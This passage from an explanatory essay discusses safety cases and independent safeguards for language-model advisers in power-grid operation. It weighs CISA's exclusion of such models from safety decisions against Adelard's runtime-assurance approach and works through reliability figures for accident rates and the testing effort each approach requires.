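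The last two parts take most of the work, and language models make both harder. Lee and colleagues point out that classical safety cases depend on a configuration that stays fixed after approval, whereas a third party may update a language model outside the system owner's control. Developers also discover a model's capabilities after training it, so new hazards can appear once the safety argument is complete. Lee and colleagues propose safety cases that engineers update continually from test results and live measurements. Their case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, which has no physical hazards, so it offers little evidence of how quickly an operator could update a safety case while a power grid is running. Operators can reduce the problem through contract terms. CISA recommends terms that let the operator disable AI features and require the vendor to report signs of improper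 advice. A grid operator could add terms that fix the model version and require notice of any change.

The University of York's AMLAS method, published in 2021, sets out a fuller safety argument for a machine-learned component. It starts from the safety requirements that the system places on the component, then requires evidence about the training data, the training and the tests. An operator using a bought-in language model can supply the requirements and the tests, but usually has no evidence about the training data or the training.

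### Should a general-purpose model have any part in safety?

CISA and its partners would keep language models out of safety decisions, in line with the National Academies' 2025 judgement. Adelard takes a less restrictive system approach, looking for cases where the rest of the system can tolerate an unreliable AI component, as in the runtime-assurance designs described earlier.

The two positions are closer than they sound. A language model behind an independent safeguard doesn't make the final safety decision, so such a design could fully follow CISA's advice. The positions differ on how much an operator may rely on the model's advice and whether a safeguard makes the model's own errors unimportant.

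Engineers still need to limit an AI model's error rate even when a protective device is there to stop the resulting errors. Suppose the device fails on one demand in 1,000, and operators working without AI make one switching error a year that it has to stop. An accident then occurs about once in 1,000 years. If an AI adviser raises the number of such errors to ten a year, accidents become ten times as frequent, although the device is as reliable as before.

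But the safeguard makes that limit loose enough to test. If the adviser makes 2,000 recommendations a year and may cause no more than one dangerous error, its failure rate must be below 0.05%, which 6,000 trials without a failure would support. Without the safeguard, the same accident rate would require about six million such trials. This is the best argument for admitting language models, because it replaces a claim nobody could demonstrate with one an operator could check within months.

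A safeguard can stop only what it recognizes, and the overload check doesn't cover the adviser's written explanations and diagnoses. An operator who no longer practises without the adviser may depend on this written advice most during an emergency. Requiring a person to approve each action is a weak defence if that person has no independent way to judge it. CISA also warns that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

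A ban also has drawbacks. People make switching errors too, and an AI adviser might flag a conflict between two maintenance notes that a tired operator has missed. Lee and colleagues observe that safety arguments for AI often rest on showing that the new system is no worse than existing practice. That is a fair test if someone has measured existing practice, including on bad days, but often nobody has.

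The safeguard argument is convincing for hazards that a separate device can detect and stop in time, such as an overloaded line. It fails when safety depends on a fact that no such device checks, such as whether the repair crew has left. CISA's advice is sounder for those decisions, and the operator should confirm the fact with the crew, not the model.
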